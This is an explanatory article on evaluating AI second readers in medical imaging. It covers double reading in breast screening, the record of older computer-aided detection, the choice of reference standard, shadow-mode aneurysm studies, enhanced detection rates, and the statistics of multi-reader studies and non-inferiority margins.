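# AI second readers in medical imaging: how to test them, route their flags and keep human review sound

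## How second reading works, with people and with AI

An AI second reader is software that examines a medical image that a person also reads, and flags the case, or a marked spot within it, if it may need another look. Hospitals use it on chest X-rays and on CT and MRI scans, but most of the evidence about it comes from breast screening. Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every few years. In many countries two people read each mammogram, which radiologists call double reading. Scotland has done this since 1990, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, so there is a long record of the benefits and drawbacks of a second human reader, and AI has to be measured against it.

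### The path of one mammogram

Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2022) describe how second reading works in Britain in *Use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening*. Women aged 50 to 70 receive a screening invitation every three years, and staff take two views of each breast. The first reader decides whether the images are normal or the woman should be recalled for more tests. A second reader then answers the same question using the same images. Readers may be radiologists, breast clinicians or specially trained radiographers, and each reads at least 5,000 mammograms a year. A single reading takes 33 to 48 seconds on average, according to the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019).

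If both readers pass the mammogram as normal, the programme invites the woman to screening again in three years. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, a further human review that decides whether to recall her. Of the 46 English centres in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, 13 used a third reader for arbitration and 33 used a group discussion. Some centres also arbitrated cases that both readers wanted to recall, to keep the number of recalls down.

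A recalled woman has a clinical examination, further imaging such as ultrasound and, if doubt remains, a needle biopsy. Most recalled women do not have cancer and return to routine screening. In 2018–19 the English programme screened 1.82 million women and found cancer in 15,285.

Some women who get a normal mammogram result notice symptoms before their next appointment, and doctors then diagnose what is called an interval cancer. Freeman and colleagues put the number of these cancers at about 6,000 a year in England, and cite an estimate that a fifth were already present at screening but went undetected.

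### Counting what the readers got right

A Dutch study followed enough women for long enough to fill in the whole account. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, tracked 99,013 double-read screens for about two years. Scaled to 1,000 women, their counts come out like this:

| Per 1,000 women screened | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
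|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 7.1 | 28.9 | 36.0 |
| Not recalled | 1.6 | 962.4 | 964.0 |
| Total | 8.7 | 991.3 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of examinations in which the disease is present (here 8.7 in 1,000, or just under 1%). Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the process identifies (7.1 of 8.7, or 81%). Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears (962.4 of 991.3, or 97%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of recalls that prove to be cancer (7.1 of 36, or 20%). By convention, the 1.6 women in the "missed" cell are those with interval cancers, though other conventions are possible.

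PPV depends heavily on prevalence. Suppose the same readers, with the same sensitivity and specificity, worked through a test set in which 250 of every 1,000 women had cancer. About 203 of their roughly 225 recalls would be correct, and PPV would rise from 20% to 90% even though the readers were no more accurate. A PPV measured on such a set is therefore a poor guide to PPV in a screening clinic.

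An AI system usually gives each examination a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which it raises a flag. This threshold is called the operating point. Lowering it catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At screening prevalence, each percentage point of specificity lost means about ten more false alarms per 1,000 women, which is more than the number of cancers among those women.

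### What the second person adds, and at what price

Two competent readers miss different cancers. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) analysed a year of routine data on 805,206 women at 33 English centres, where double reading found 7,055 cancers. Only the second reader had spotted 627 of them, or 8.9%. That fits the Royal College of Radiologists' rule of thumb that about a tenth of the cancers in any centre will be found by only one of the two readers.

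How many false alarms a second reader adds depends on how a programme combines the two opinions. The Dutch centres recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall, with no arbitration. The first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second reader added 612 recalls and 82 cancers, or between six and seven false alarms for each extra cancer. In England, the first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of women and at least one reader wanted to recall 6.19%, but arbitration cut the final figure to 4.08%. English double reading therefore found more cancer than the first reader alone, with fewer recalls. Arbitration may also have sent home some women with a cancer that one reader had seen, but we cannot tell how many from a count of detected cancers.

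Another limit of arbitration, stated in Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016), is that the arbitrator can raise specificity but not sensitivity. The arbitrator sees only cases that at least one reader has picked out, so a cancer that both readers passed never reaches arbitration. Some uses of AI aim to find these missed cancers.

The benefit of finding the extra cancers is debatable. In the English data, the cancers that only the second reader found were smaller (invasive ones averaged 14.2 mm against 16.7 mm) and of lower grade, and more of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct (30.5% against 22.0%). Screening aims to find dangerous tumours while they are small, but some small, slow-growing lesions would never have troubled the woman, so diagnosing them leads to treatment she didn't need. Freeman and colleagues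 cite an estimate that 19% of screen-detected cancers are overdiagnosed in this way. The same doubt applies to any extra cancers that AI finds.

The European Commission's guideline group suggested double reading, with consensus or arbitration, over single reading. Of the 20 members entitled to vote on the size of the benefit, ten called it small and nine moderate. Their evidence came mostly from the days of film and was mixed on false alarms. One pooled analysis found that double reading produced ten fewer per 1,000 women, while another found about four more. Differences in how programmes settled disagreements probably explain part of this discrepancy, given the contrast between the Dutch and English results.

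The main burden of second reading is readers' time, which is harder to find than money. Coolen and colleagues put the cost of a Dutch screening examination in 2014 at €66, with less than a tenth of that going to radiologists. At 33 to 48 seconds each, a second reading of 1,000 mammograms takes 9 to 13 hours of a trained reader's time. In the Dutch programme, that work found about 0.8 extra cancers and produced 5.4 extra false alarms. This estimate assumes that first readers would work the same way without a second reader, which Coolen and colleagues admit they could not check.

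### Four places for the software

AI can enter this process at several points, and the main difference between them is when a person sees its output.

AI can replace the second reader. The first reader judges the mammogram without any AI output, the software judges it separately, and a person sees the AI result only at arbitration. This could remove close to half of the ordinary readings, though arbitrating each additional disagreement between reader and software uses some of the time saved.

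AI can check cases after the human decision. People read as usual, and the software then picks out the most suspicious mammograms among those they have passed as normal. In one version, an extra read, flagged cases go to a further human review. In another, usually called a safety net, the reader who has just judged the case normal gets an alert to look again. Either way, the reader has committed to an opinion before seeing the flag. These checks add to the reading work, but they can find cancers in cases that would never reach ordinary arbitration.

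As a reading aid, the software shows marks or a score while the reader is still deciding. Help is most useful at that point, but it also influences the reader's own judgement, so a wrong or missing mark can lead a good reader to make a mistake (psychologists call this automation bias).

Finally, AI can score and sort the cases before anyone opens them. The score determines whether two people, one or none will read a mammogram, or how soon it will be read. Readers don't have to see the score, though they may guess at it from the queue a case arrives in. The danger is that cancers with low scores get the least human attention.

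Official advice depends on the role AI plays. The European Commission's current *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as printed in July 2026, suggest adding AI support to double reading but suggest against replacing two readers with one reader supported by AI. The guideline group rated the certainty of the evidence for both suggestions as very low. Ten Italian scientific societies have since gone further and would let AI choose which mammograms get one reader and which get two, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*. They also advise against replacing the second radiologist with AI. The societies' two positions are slightly at odds, because a woman whom the software assigns to single reading has in effect lost her second radiologist.

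### The first attempt: computer-aided detection

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammography, the R2 ImageChecker. *Expanding Horizons*, a review of AI in breast imaging, describes how it worked. A laser scanner digitised the film, and two algorithms analysed the image in parallel. One searched for calcifications, defined as at least three bright spots above a set threshold, and the other for masses with lines radiating from a centre. Its developers had trained it on only several hundred cases, and it took about six minutes per examination. The radiologist was supposed to read the mammogram first and only then look at the software's marks.

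Early results looked good. In a study by Freer and Ulissey, which *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* summarises, CAD raised the number of cancers found by 19.5%, while the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. But the radiologists dismissed 97.4% of its marks.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) spread in the United States more because of payment than evidence. In 2001 American radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) put the cost at over $400 million a year. American programmes rarely use double reading, as NIHR Evidence's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't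 decline over time* notes, so CAD was the only second look available to most of these women.

In a large study of everyday practice, Joshua Fenton and colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002. According to NIH's summary, *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), recalls rose by 32% and biopsies by 20% with CAD, but early detection did not clearly improve. Radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every real cancer the software marked.

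These may have been early adopters still learning to use an early product on film. Lehman and colleagues largely addressed that concern with 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and the detection rate was 4.1 per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it, 83.3% against 89.6%. That last result deserves caution, as Lehman and colleagues say, because it comes from a subgroup, the mammograms were not randomised, and these radiologists typically used CAD for 93% of their cases, which leaves few and perhaps unusual cases for comparison.

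CAD could find cancers but failed to help radiologists find them, partly because it produced so many false marks. Lehman and colleagues considered the most optimistic case, in which CAD raises sensitivity by a fifth. It would then mark one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to pick that mark out from among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. Leaving lesions unmarked probably did harm as well. In an earlier reader study by Taplin and colleagues, radiologists were less likely to call a visible, non-calcified lesion abnormal when CAD had not marked it.

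Some evidence on CAD is more favourable. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a trial of 31,057 women at three English centres that compared one reader using CAD with two readers. Detection rates were almost identical, at 7.02 per 1,000 with CAD and 7.06 with two readers, according to *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, but recalls were higher with CAD, at 3.9% against 3.4%. These results are hard to reconcile with the American findings. The difference may be partly because American radiologists already recalled more than twice as large a share of women, which left less for CAD's marks to add.

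### What is different now

Older CAD programs relied on hand-designed descriptions of what a suspicious spot looks like. Deep neural networks learn their own descriptions from large numbers of labelled images, and they have clearly outperformed the older approach across computer vision since 2012, according to *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*.

The change of role may matter as much. CAD showed its marks to every reader on every case and left readers to sort through them. A system that produces one reliable score per examination can run in the background, and people need to deal with its output only in the few cases where it disagrees with a human decision. When Freeman and colleagues reviewed the field for the UK's screening committee, all seven accuracy studies they found had measured AI on a single read, and none had measured it within a screening pathway.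 Trials in working programmes have since begun to do so.

Laboratory studies had shown that CAD software could mark cancers on selected mammograms, but those results predicted very little about its performance in the clinic. Trials of second readers therefore have to test whether readers, software and arbitration together find more disease than the readers did before, and whether the gain justifies the extra false alarms and hours of human work.

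## Deciding what counts as a missed finding

To say that a reader missed a finding, an investigator needs separate evidence that it was there. Researchers call this evidence the reference standard, and the results can depend heavily on which one they choose. In *Worthwhile or Not?*, a study of AI that searches routine brain MRI scans for aneurysms (bulges in a weakened artery wall), neuroradiologists scored every suspicious spot from 0 to 3. If only a score of 3 counts as an aneurysm, 16 of the 854 scans contained one. Counting scores of 2 as well raises that number to 32, and including scores of 1 raises it to 66. The software marked the same 314 spots under all three rules, but the share of its marks that were right rises from 5% to 10% to 21%.

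### Four kinds of evidence

Biopsy is the firmest evidence of cancer, because a pathologist examines the tissue itself. But doctors take tissue only when someone already suspects cancer, so a study that relies on biopsy alone can't count cancers that every reader missed. It also can't show whether an AI flag was correct for a woman whom nobody recalled. The rough equivalent for aneurysms is catheter angiography, which films the arteries after a doctor injects dye through a tube. Wei and colleagues, whose work AuntMinnie covers in *AI model can detect, segment cerebral aneurysms on CTA*, call it the current reference standard but note that it is invasive and not used for screening. Patients who have had an angiogram are therefore an unusual group.

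Follow-up has the great advantage of covering everyone, including the people nobody flagged. Coolen and colleagues could count the cancers that Dutch readers missed only because they waited for them to appear. But a cancer diagnosed eighteen months after a normal mammogram may have been visible on it, present but invisible, or not there yet. Waiting longer also adds cancers found at the next screening visit, and measured sensitivity can then drop to near 48%. Follow-up also works badly for silent conditions. O'Sullivan (2026) explains in *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection* that many unruptured aneurysms cause no symptoms. Follow-up would therefore never reveal most of the missed ones.

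An expert panel gives an answer within weeks. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI*, a study of tears in the wall of the aorta, used a typical panel, in which two radiologists judged each scan independently and a third judged the scans on which they disagreed. But a panel can recognise only what the image shows, and its verdict depends on who sits on it. In a 2024 abstract from the American Roentgen Ray Society (ARRS), a team gave four neuroradiology readers 30 scans on which AI had flagged an aneurysm that the radiology report did not mention. The first reader accepted 21. If that reader had been the study's only expert, the other nine flags would have been counted as false alarms, even if the other three readers would have accepted them.

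The original radiology report is the cheapest standard, and very large studies often use it, with a language program sorting the reports into positive and negative. But whenever the AI correctly flags something the radiologist overlooked, the study scores the AI as wrong. *AI-Based CXR First Reading* scored AI against single-reader reports on 4,752 chest X-rays, then had experts review a random sample. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 92%, so even an AI that made no mistakes would have been marked wrong on some X-rays.

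*Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* faced the same difficulty. Its authors suspected that reports left out some fractures, so they compared 11 of the AI-only flags with a CT scan from the same hospital visit. They chose those 11 partly because a CT existed, and patients who get a CT are probably more badly injured than most, so the comparison can show that reports omit real fractures but not how often.

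### Missed, invisible or not worth mentioning

Radiologists also leave things out of reports on purpose. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, AI output disagreed with the report on 5,289 of 25,104 X-rays (21%). An external radiologist reviewed all the disagreements and found 47 examinations (0.2% of all the X-rays) with a clinically relevant finding that the report had left out. In the other disagreements, the software was wrong or the finding didn't matter. Some reports, for instance, used a phrase such as "known extensive disease" where the software listed each abnormality.

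So the same data support a "miss rate" of 21% or 0.2%, and the second is much closer to what a patient would mean by a miss. It may be a little low, because the external radiologist spent about three seconds on the average case, which is long enough to reject an obvious error but perhaps not to recognise a faint nodule.

A similar gap appears when readers search for several kinds of lesion at once. Six radiologists in *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* found 61% of all distinct lesions in a set of liver CT scans, but 78% of the metastases from bowel cancer. A single detection rate combines serious misses, such as metastases, with misses that usually aren't serious, such as harmless cysts.

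One way to identify real misses is to ask what a doctor would have done about the finding. In *Worthwhile or Not?*, the neuroradiologists recommended catheter angiography for 13 of the 16 AI-marked spots with the top score of 3. For the 34 spots that scored 1, they mostly recommended a follow-up MRI, and for seven of them they recommended nothing. The original reports had omitted 14 of the 16 top-scoring spots. Those 14 look like real misses because they were visible on the scan and important enough to act on.

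For interval cancers, the harder judgement is whether the earlier image showed anything. A review led by UCLA researchers, which Green Prophet summarises, found that AI could pick out an estimated 5% to 78% or so of interval cancers on the previous mammogram, depending on the study, system and method. Hindsight probably accounts for some of that spread. A radiologist who knows where a tumour later appeared can find faint signs there that nobody could reasonably have acted on at the time.

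### Right patient, wrong spot

Researchers also have to decide whether to score by case or by location. Case-level scoring measures whether the AI flagged an examination that contained disease, while location-level scoring measures whether it marked the disease itself.

Suppose a woman has a small cancer in her left breast and a harmless scar in her right, and the software marks only the scar. Case-level scoring counts this as a success. In practice, a radiologist looks at the mark, recognises a scar and closes the case without finding the cancer. A second reader that marks the wrong place may do no good, and case-level figures won't show this.

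Sensitivity by patient and sensitivity by lesion differ more when patients have multiple lesions. The aneurysm model in *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* had a sensitivity of 93% by patient and 87% by lesion on the same 1,810 cases. A patient with two aneurysms counts as detected if the software finds either one, even though the one it misses could be more dangerous.

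Location-level scoring takes more work, because somebody has to mark every lesion and set a rule for how close a mark must be to count. RSNA's *2025 AI challenge winners* (2025) explains that the Radiological Society of North America used more than 60 expert radiologists to label scans for its 2025 aneurysm competition, and that entrants had to place each aneurysm in one of 13 locations. Hospitals testing a product on their own patients rarely have that much expert labour available, and many settle for case-level results.

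### The Northwell study

A study published in September 2026 illustrates most of these problems. Researchers at Northwell Health, a large American hospital network, tested Aidoc's aneurysm detector on 3,856 CT angiograms, which are CT scans with dye in the blood vessels. They ran the software in shadow mode, meaning it processed cases as they arrived but the hospital hid its output from the radiologists, who worked as usual. When the software and the radiologist disagreed, independent neuroradiologists reviewed the images and decided which was right, according to Russo in *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans*.

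Shadow mode is useful because it tests the software on the hospital's own scanners and ordinary mix of patients, and because the software cannot influence the human reading. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, by contrast, compared AI results with the reports of 18 chest radiologists who could all see the AI output, so agreement between the two is little evidence of what those radiologists would have found alone. The drawback of shadow mode is that the software may flag a real aneurysm while the patient's doctors remain unaware of it, so how soon the expert review happens matters to patients as well as to researchers.

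The software flagged 101 cases that the radiologists had not reported. The experts confirmed 55 and rejected 46. The radiologists found 30 aneurysms that the software missed. If both found *x* aneurysms, the radiologists found *x* + 30 of the *x* + 85 known aneurysms. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) gives the radiologists' sensitivity as 71.8%, so *x* is about 110.

| Confirmed aneurysms | AI flagged | AI did not flag |
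|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reported | 110 | 30 |
| Radiologist did not report | 55 | unknown |

The other published results follow from this table:

- Radiologists' sensitivity: (110 + 30) / 195 = 71.8%
- AI sensitivity: (110 + 55) / 195 = 84.6%
- Gain from adding the AI's findings: 55 / 140 = 39%

The positive predictive values are also consistent. The AI made 165 correct flags and 46 wrong ones, so 78.2% were correct. The radiologists' 92.7% implies about 11 wrong reports. But 78.2% overstates the software's value as a second reader, because 110 of its correct flags only repeated what the radiologist had already reported. Of the remaining 101 flags, 54% were correct. A reviewer would therefore check fewer than two flags for each extra aneurysm, still far fewer than with the old computer-aided detection programs.

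Among hospital inpatients, the software found 18 additional aneurysms and produced seven false alarms. Among outpatients, it found only four additional aneurysms and produced more false alarms than that. A hospital that scans mainly outpatients should not expect a 39% gain with so few false alarms.

It is also unclear how many of the 55 needed to be found. Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, the lead author, told Medical News Today that the aneurysms the radiologists had missed were mostly small, but argued that small ones can still matter because shape and location also affect the risk. Her argument is reasonable, but the study did not follow the patients to see what happened to them. According to *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection*, American regulators had cleared Aidoc's algorithm for flagging aneurysms above 5 mm. Some of Northwell's gain may therefore come from aneurysms too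 small to be covered by that clearance.

### The cases nobody looked at again

The bottom right cell of the table is unknown because the experts reviewed only disagreements. Radiologist and software both passed about 3,600 scans as normal, and the study counted every one of them as free of aneurysms. Any aneurysm that both missed is absent from the 195, so both sensitivities are too high. (The 110 agreed cases have the reverse problem: if both mistook a normal bend in an artery for an aneurysm, nobody corrected it.)

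A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how many aneurysms both the radiologists and the software missed. The software found 110 of the 140 aneurysms that the radiologists found, or 79%. If it also found 79% of the ones they missed, then its 55 extra aneurysms imply that the radiologists missed about 70, including 15 that the software missed too. Adding those 15 raises the total from 195 to 210 and lowers the estimated sensitivity to 67% for the radiologists and 79% for the software.

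This assumes that the two miss aneurysms independently, which is unlikely because a tiny aneurysm, or one hidden behind bone, is hard for both to find. In an invented example with 100 easy aneurysms and 100 hard ones, the radiologist and the software each find 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both find the same 90 aneurysms, each finds 30 that the other misses, and both miss the remaining 50. The shortcut would estimate that both miss only 30 × 30 / 90 = 10. A study that reviewed only disagreements would report a sensitivity of 80% for each reader, when the true figure is 60%.

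The error could go the other way if software were best at finding what people most often miss. Northwell's small extra aneurysms are some evidence of this, but I doubt the effect outweighs the difficulty of seeing small things.

Northwell's design is common. A Stony Brook University study, covered in AuntMinnie's *AANS* (2025), tested a rival product, Rapid Aneurysm, on 11,694 CT angiograms. Reviewers confirmed aneurysms in 524 of the 1,206 scans that the software or a radiologist had flagged. The software alone had found 150 of these and the radiologists alone 63. The software's reported sensitivity of 87.8% doesn't account for aneurysms that both missed in the other 10,488 scans. The independence shortcut gives an estimate of about 30 more aneurysms there, and again the real number is probably higher.

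The remedy is for experts to review a random sample of the cases that both the AI and the radiologist passed. *AI-Based CXR First Reading* did this with chest X-rays. It takes a lot of work when disease is rare. If 15 aneurysms were present in the 3,600 Northwell scans that both called normal, a random sample of 500 would contain about two, too few for a reliable estimate. Researchers can improve their chances of finding missed disease by sampling more heavily from scans that scored just below the AI's operating point, then correcting for the uneven sampling. In breast screening, follow-up reveals some of the missed cancers without extra reading.

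### The enhanced detection rate

Northwell's 39% is what researchers call an enhanced detection rate, the number of confirmed findings that only the AI made divided by the number that the human readers made. Cases that both missed appear in neither number, so the rate is 55 / 140 whether Northwell's radiologists and software both missed 15 aneurysms or 150. This makes the rate more robust than either sensitivity.

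The rate is easy to misread, however, because it depends on how well the radiologists did. An abstract on Aidoc's website reports a study of AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. On 2,349 scans that doctors had ordered to look for clots, radiologists found 142 and the AI added 17, an enhanced detection rate of 12%. On 4,609 scans ordered for other reasons, radiologists found 32 and the AI added 12, a rate of 38%. The AI found about seven extra patients per 1,000 scans in the first group and fewer than three in the second, even though the second group's rate was three times as high.

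The reviewer in that study also called six of the AI-only flags in the first group "questionably positive", and counting them would raise the rate from 12% to 16%. Several of the extra patients were already taking blood thinners. The abstract presents this as reassuring because the misses had done little harm, but it also means that those patients would have gained little from having their clots found sooner.

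The largest set of enhanced detection rates comes from a company reporting on its own product. In November 2026 Mosaic Clinical Technologies, a subsidiary of the American radiology group Radiology Partners, announced results for vision-language models, which examine a scan and draft a written report. The company ran them on 237,905 CT and X-ray examinations that radiologists had already read without AI. Panels of radiologists then reviewed a random subset of the cases in which the AI draft, the original report or both contained a finding, without knowing which source each finding came from. This blinding is a strength because reviewers who know that a flag came from AI may be more likely to accept or dismiss it. But like Northwell's experts, the panels did not review cases in which neither source contained a finding.

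Mosaic reports an average enhanced detection rate of about 40% across 50 conditions, ranging from 5.2% to 109.6%. The average gives each condition equal weight, however rare it is. A rate of 109.6% means that the original reports contained fewer than half of the confirmed cases of that condition. Radiologists may overlook one condition that often, but it seems at least as likely that they saw many of these findings and thought them too minor to mention, as with the chest X-rays above, and the company describes its CT conditions as "broadly-defined". The announcement also omits the number of AI-only findings the panels rejected, so readers can't work out how many false leads a radiologist would have to check for each true one.

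Even if measured perfectly, the enhanced detection rate is only the gain a hospital would get if radiologists accepted every correct flag, rejected every wrong one and otherwise read exactly as before. Computer-aided detection failed on those points. Goldberg-Stein said the Northwell result suggests that "radiologists using AI will outperform those who do not", but no radiologist in that study used AI. Mosaic does have radiologists working from its drafts, under a research protocol, and reports that they became 27% more efficient on CT and 31% on X-rays. The company has not said how many of the extra findings its radiologists kept in the reports they signed.

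## Comparing readers with and without AI on a test set

Researchers learn how radiologists respond to AI flags by having a group of them judge the same set of old cases with and without the software. Manufacturers of detection software typically run this kind of study, called a multi-reader, multi-case study, to show that their product helps.

### Running the study

*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical example from Singapore. The team collected mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. Seventeen radiologists read all 500 without AI, then read them again with AI after a month's break, for a total of 17,000 readings. With ordinary screening mammograms, the team would have needed about 29,000 women at the Dutch prevalence to get the same 250 cancers, which is why nearly all such studies use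 an enriched test set.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to run this comparison well in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance for makers of detection software. The cases should come from the kind of patients the product is for. Researchers may add extra cases with disease or extra difficult cases, but the FDA advises against choosing cases by how the software performed on them. The readers should resemble the product's eventual users and not include anyone who helped set the reference standard. Goh's readers all came from one hospital and 13 of the 17 were trainees, so the results may not hold for experienced screening readers.

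In a fully crossed design, every reader judges every case both with and without AI. This gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases, because a difficult case or a strict reader affects both sides of the comparison.

The order of reading matters too. In the crossover design that the FDA describes, readers see half of the cases with AI and the other half without it in the first session, then swap in the second. The FDA recommends a washout period of at least four weeks between sessions so that readers forget the images. Goh's team left a month but always put the unaided session first. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of six radiologists and 258 examinations, also put the unaided session first and left only two weeks. When the unaided session always comes first, any improvement from practice or from remembering a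 case looks like a benefit of AI.

These shortcuts are common. Zhao, Packer and colleagues, in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 multi-reader studies and had concerns about bias in half of them. In the studies that had a washout, it lasted from one week to six months. Pooled sensitivity rose from 67% without AI to 79% with it, and specificity rose from 82% to 87%, but the true gains may be smaller because of the possible bias.

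Software meant for use after the human reading allows a simpler design, in which the reader gives an opinion, sees the AI output straight away and may then change the opinion, so no washout is needed. But readers who know they will get a second chance may be careless the first time, which exaggerates the benefit of the AI. The FDA suggests having readers judge some randomly chosen cases without any AI output, and not telling them which cases these are until they have committed to an answer.

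### Scoring readers

Researchers should choose the main measure, or endpoint, before anyone reads a case. Otherwise they can pick whichever measure happened to improve. The usual choice is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Readers score how suspicious each case looks, and the curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every score threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half.

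Suppose a reader gives two cancers scores of 80 and 40, and three normal cases scores of 60, 30 and 10. The cancer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one cancer and one normal case, so the area under the ROC curve is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

ROC area is useful because it separates a reader's skill from their willingness to recall. A reader who only becomes more cautious recalls more women but moves along the same curve, so the area doesn't change. But the area measures how well a reader ranks cases, and patients are affected by the reader's decisions. In Kwon's study the area rose from 0.921 to 0.953 with AI, a statistically significant gain, while sensitivity went from 94.2% to 96.3% and specificity from 64.0% to 71.6%, neither of which was a significant change. The specificity gain could well be real, as six readers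 may be too few to establish a gain of that size. Readers may also have borrowed some of the software's ranking without changing many decisions, because they saw its estimated likelihood of cancer before entering their own. The FDA recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity alongside ROC area, based on the readers' explicit decisions rather than a threshold that researchers apply to the scores afterwards.

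Ordinary ROC area also scores by case, so a reader can get credit even for suspecting the wrong spot. The free-response ROC (FROC) curve accounts for location by plotting the share of lesions that readers mark correctly against the number of false marks per examination. In the related location-specific ROC (LROC) curve, readers get credit for a diseased case only if they also point to the right place.

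The JAFROC figure of merit is a common summary of free-response data. *Effect of reconstruction methods and x-ray tube current–time product on nodule detection* defines it as the probability that a reader rates a true lesion above every mark on a normal case. An unmarked lesion gets the lowest possible rating, so a mark in the wrong place no longer earns credit. The version in that study also gives each patient equal weight, so one person with ten nodules doesn't dominate the result.

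### Why readers and cases both count as samples

If six radiologists do better with AI on 258 cases, a hospital wants to know whether its own radiologists would do better on its own patients. Both the readers and the cases are samples from larger populations, and a different sample of either would give a somewhat different result. An analysis that accounts for variation in only the readers or only the cases will make the result look more certain than it is.

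The standard method is the Obuchowski–Rockette analysis. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, explain that it includes the older Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method as a special case. With *r* readers in a fully crossed study, their equations give the variance of the measured difference in average ROC area between two conditions as:

Variance = (2 / *r*) × [*T* + *E* − *C*₁ + (*r* − 1) × (*C*₂ − *C*₃)]

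- *T* is the variation in how much individual readers truly benefit. If AI helps some readers and hinders others, *T* is large.
- *E* is the error in one reader's measured area, which comes from the luck of the case sample and from the reader's own inconsistency.
- *C*₁ is the extent to which errors go together when the same reader works under both conditions. A batch of hard cases lowers both results, so much of this error cancels out.
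- *C*₂ and *C*₃ are the extent to which errors go together between different readers, under the same condition and under different conditions.

Each reader's overall skill doesn't appear in the formula because it affects both sessions and cancels out of the difference. Adding cases can't make up for having very few readers, because even unlimited cases remove only the error terms and leave 2*T*/*r*. Adding readers can't make up for having very few cases either, since 2(*C*₂ − *C*₃) remains however many readers there are.

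Hillis and Schartz illustrate this with a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI, in 45 patients who had one and 69 who did not. The average areas under the ROC curve were 0.941 and 0.897, a difference of 0.044 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.00036 to 0.088. Their variance estimates imply that having more radiologists read the same 114 cases would have narrowed the interval from about ±0.044 to ±0.028 at best.

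They then calculated how many cases a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05. Five readers would need 213 cases, and eight would need 134. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. Five readers would need 126 cases if the result had to apply only to those five. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any study whose results are meant to generalise to other readers. The medians in Zhao's review were 5.5 readers and about 160 cases, which is fewer cases than this example would require with that many readers, although the right number depends on the task.

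Goh's results show how much the analysis can matter. With AI, the four senior trainees' sensitivity rose by 8.7 percentage points (interval 4.5 to 13) in a permutation test on the percentages, and their ROC area rose by 0.027 (interval −0.014 to 0.068) in an Obuchowski–Rockette analysis. The difference in measures may explain part of the discrepancy, but the second analysis also allows for having tested only four people. Goh and colleagues conclude that AI significantly improved the trainees' performance, but the less certain ROC result is probably the better guide to how AI would affect trainees at other hospitals.

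Some statisticians want to use outside evidence when a study has few readers. *Interpretable Bayesian Modeling for Multireader Multicase Studies* (Jacobs, Steffen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that starts from a plausible range of effects and pulls extreme results towards it. In the paper's simulations, the model made smaller errors than a simple linear model, but its results depend partly on the range the researchers chose at the start.

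### Non-inferiority and the choice of margin

Sometimes researchers only want to show that a new process is not much worse than the old one, for instance because it saves readers' time. They then run a non-inferiority test. They choose a margin, the largest loss they will accept, and declare the new process non-inferior if the confidence interval rules out a loss that large.

The aorta study shows how the choice of margin can decide the result. If the MRI method with the larger area is the standard and the other method is new, the data are compatible with a loss of up to 0.088. With the same images and readers, the new method fails at a margin of 0.05 and passes at a margin of 0.10, even though it came very close to being significantly worse than the standard (p = 0.0517).

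A non-inferiority margin that sounds small can also be too large. In the Dutch screening data, the second reader found about 0.8 extra cancers per 1,000 women, out of 8.7 present, which is between nine and ten percentage points of sensitivity. With a margin of ten points, a programme could lose everything its second reader contributes and still call the result non-inferior. The margin should therefore be well below what the second reader adds.

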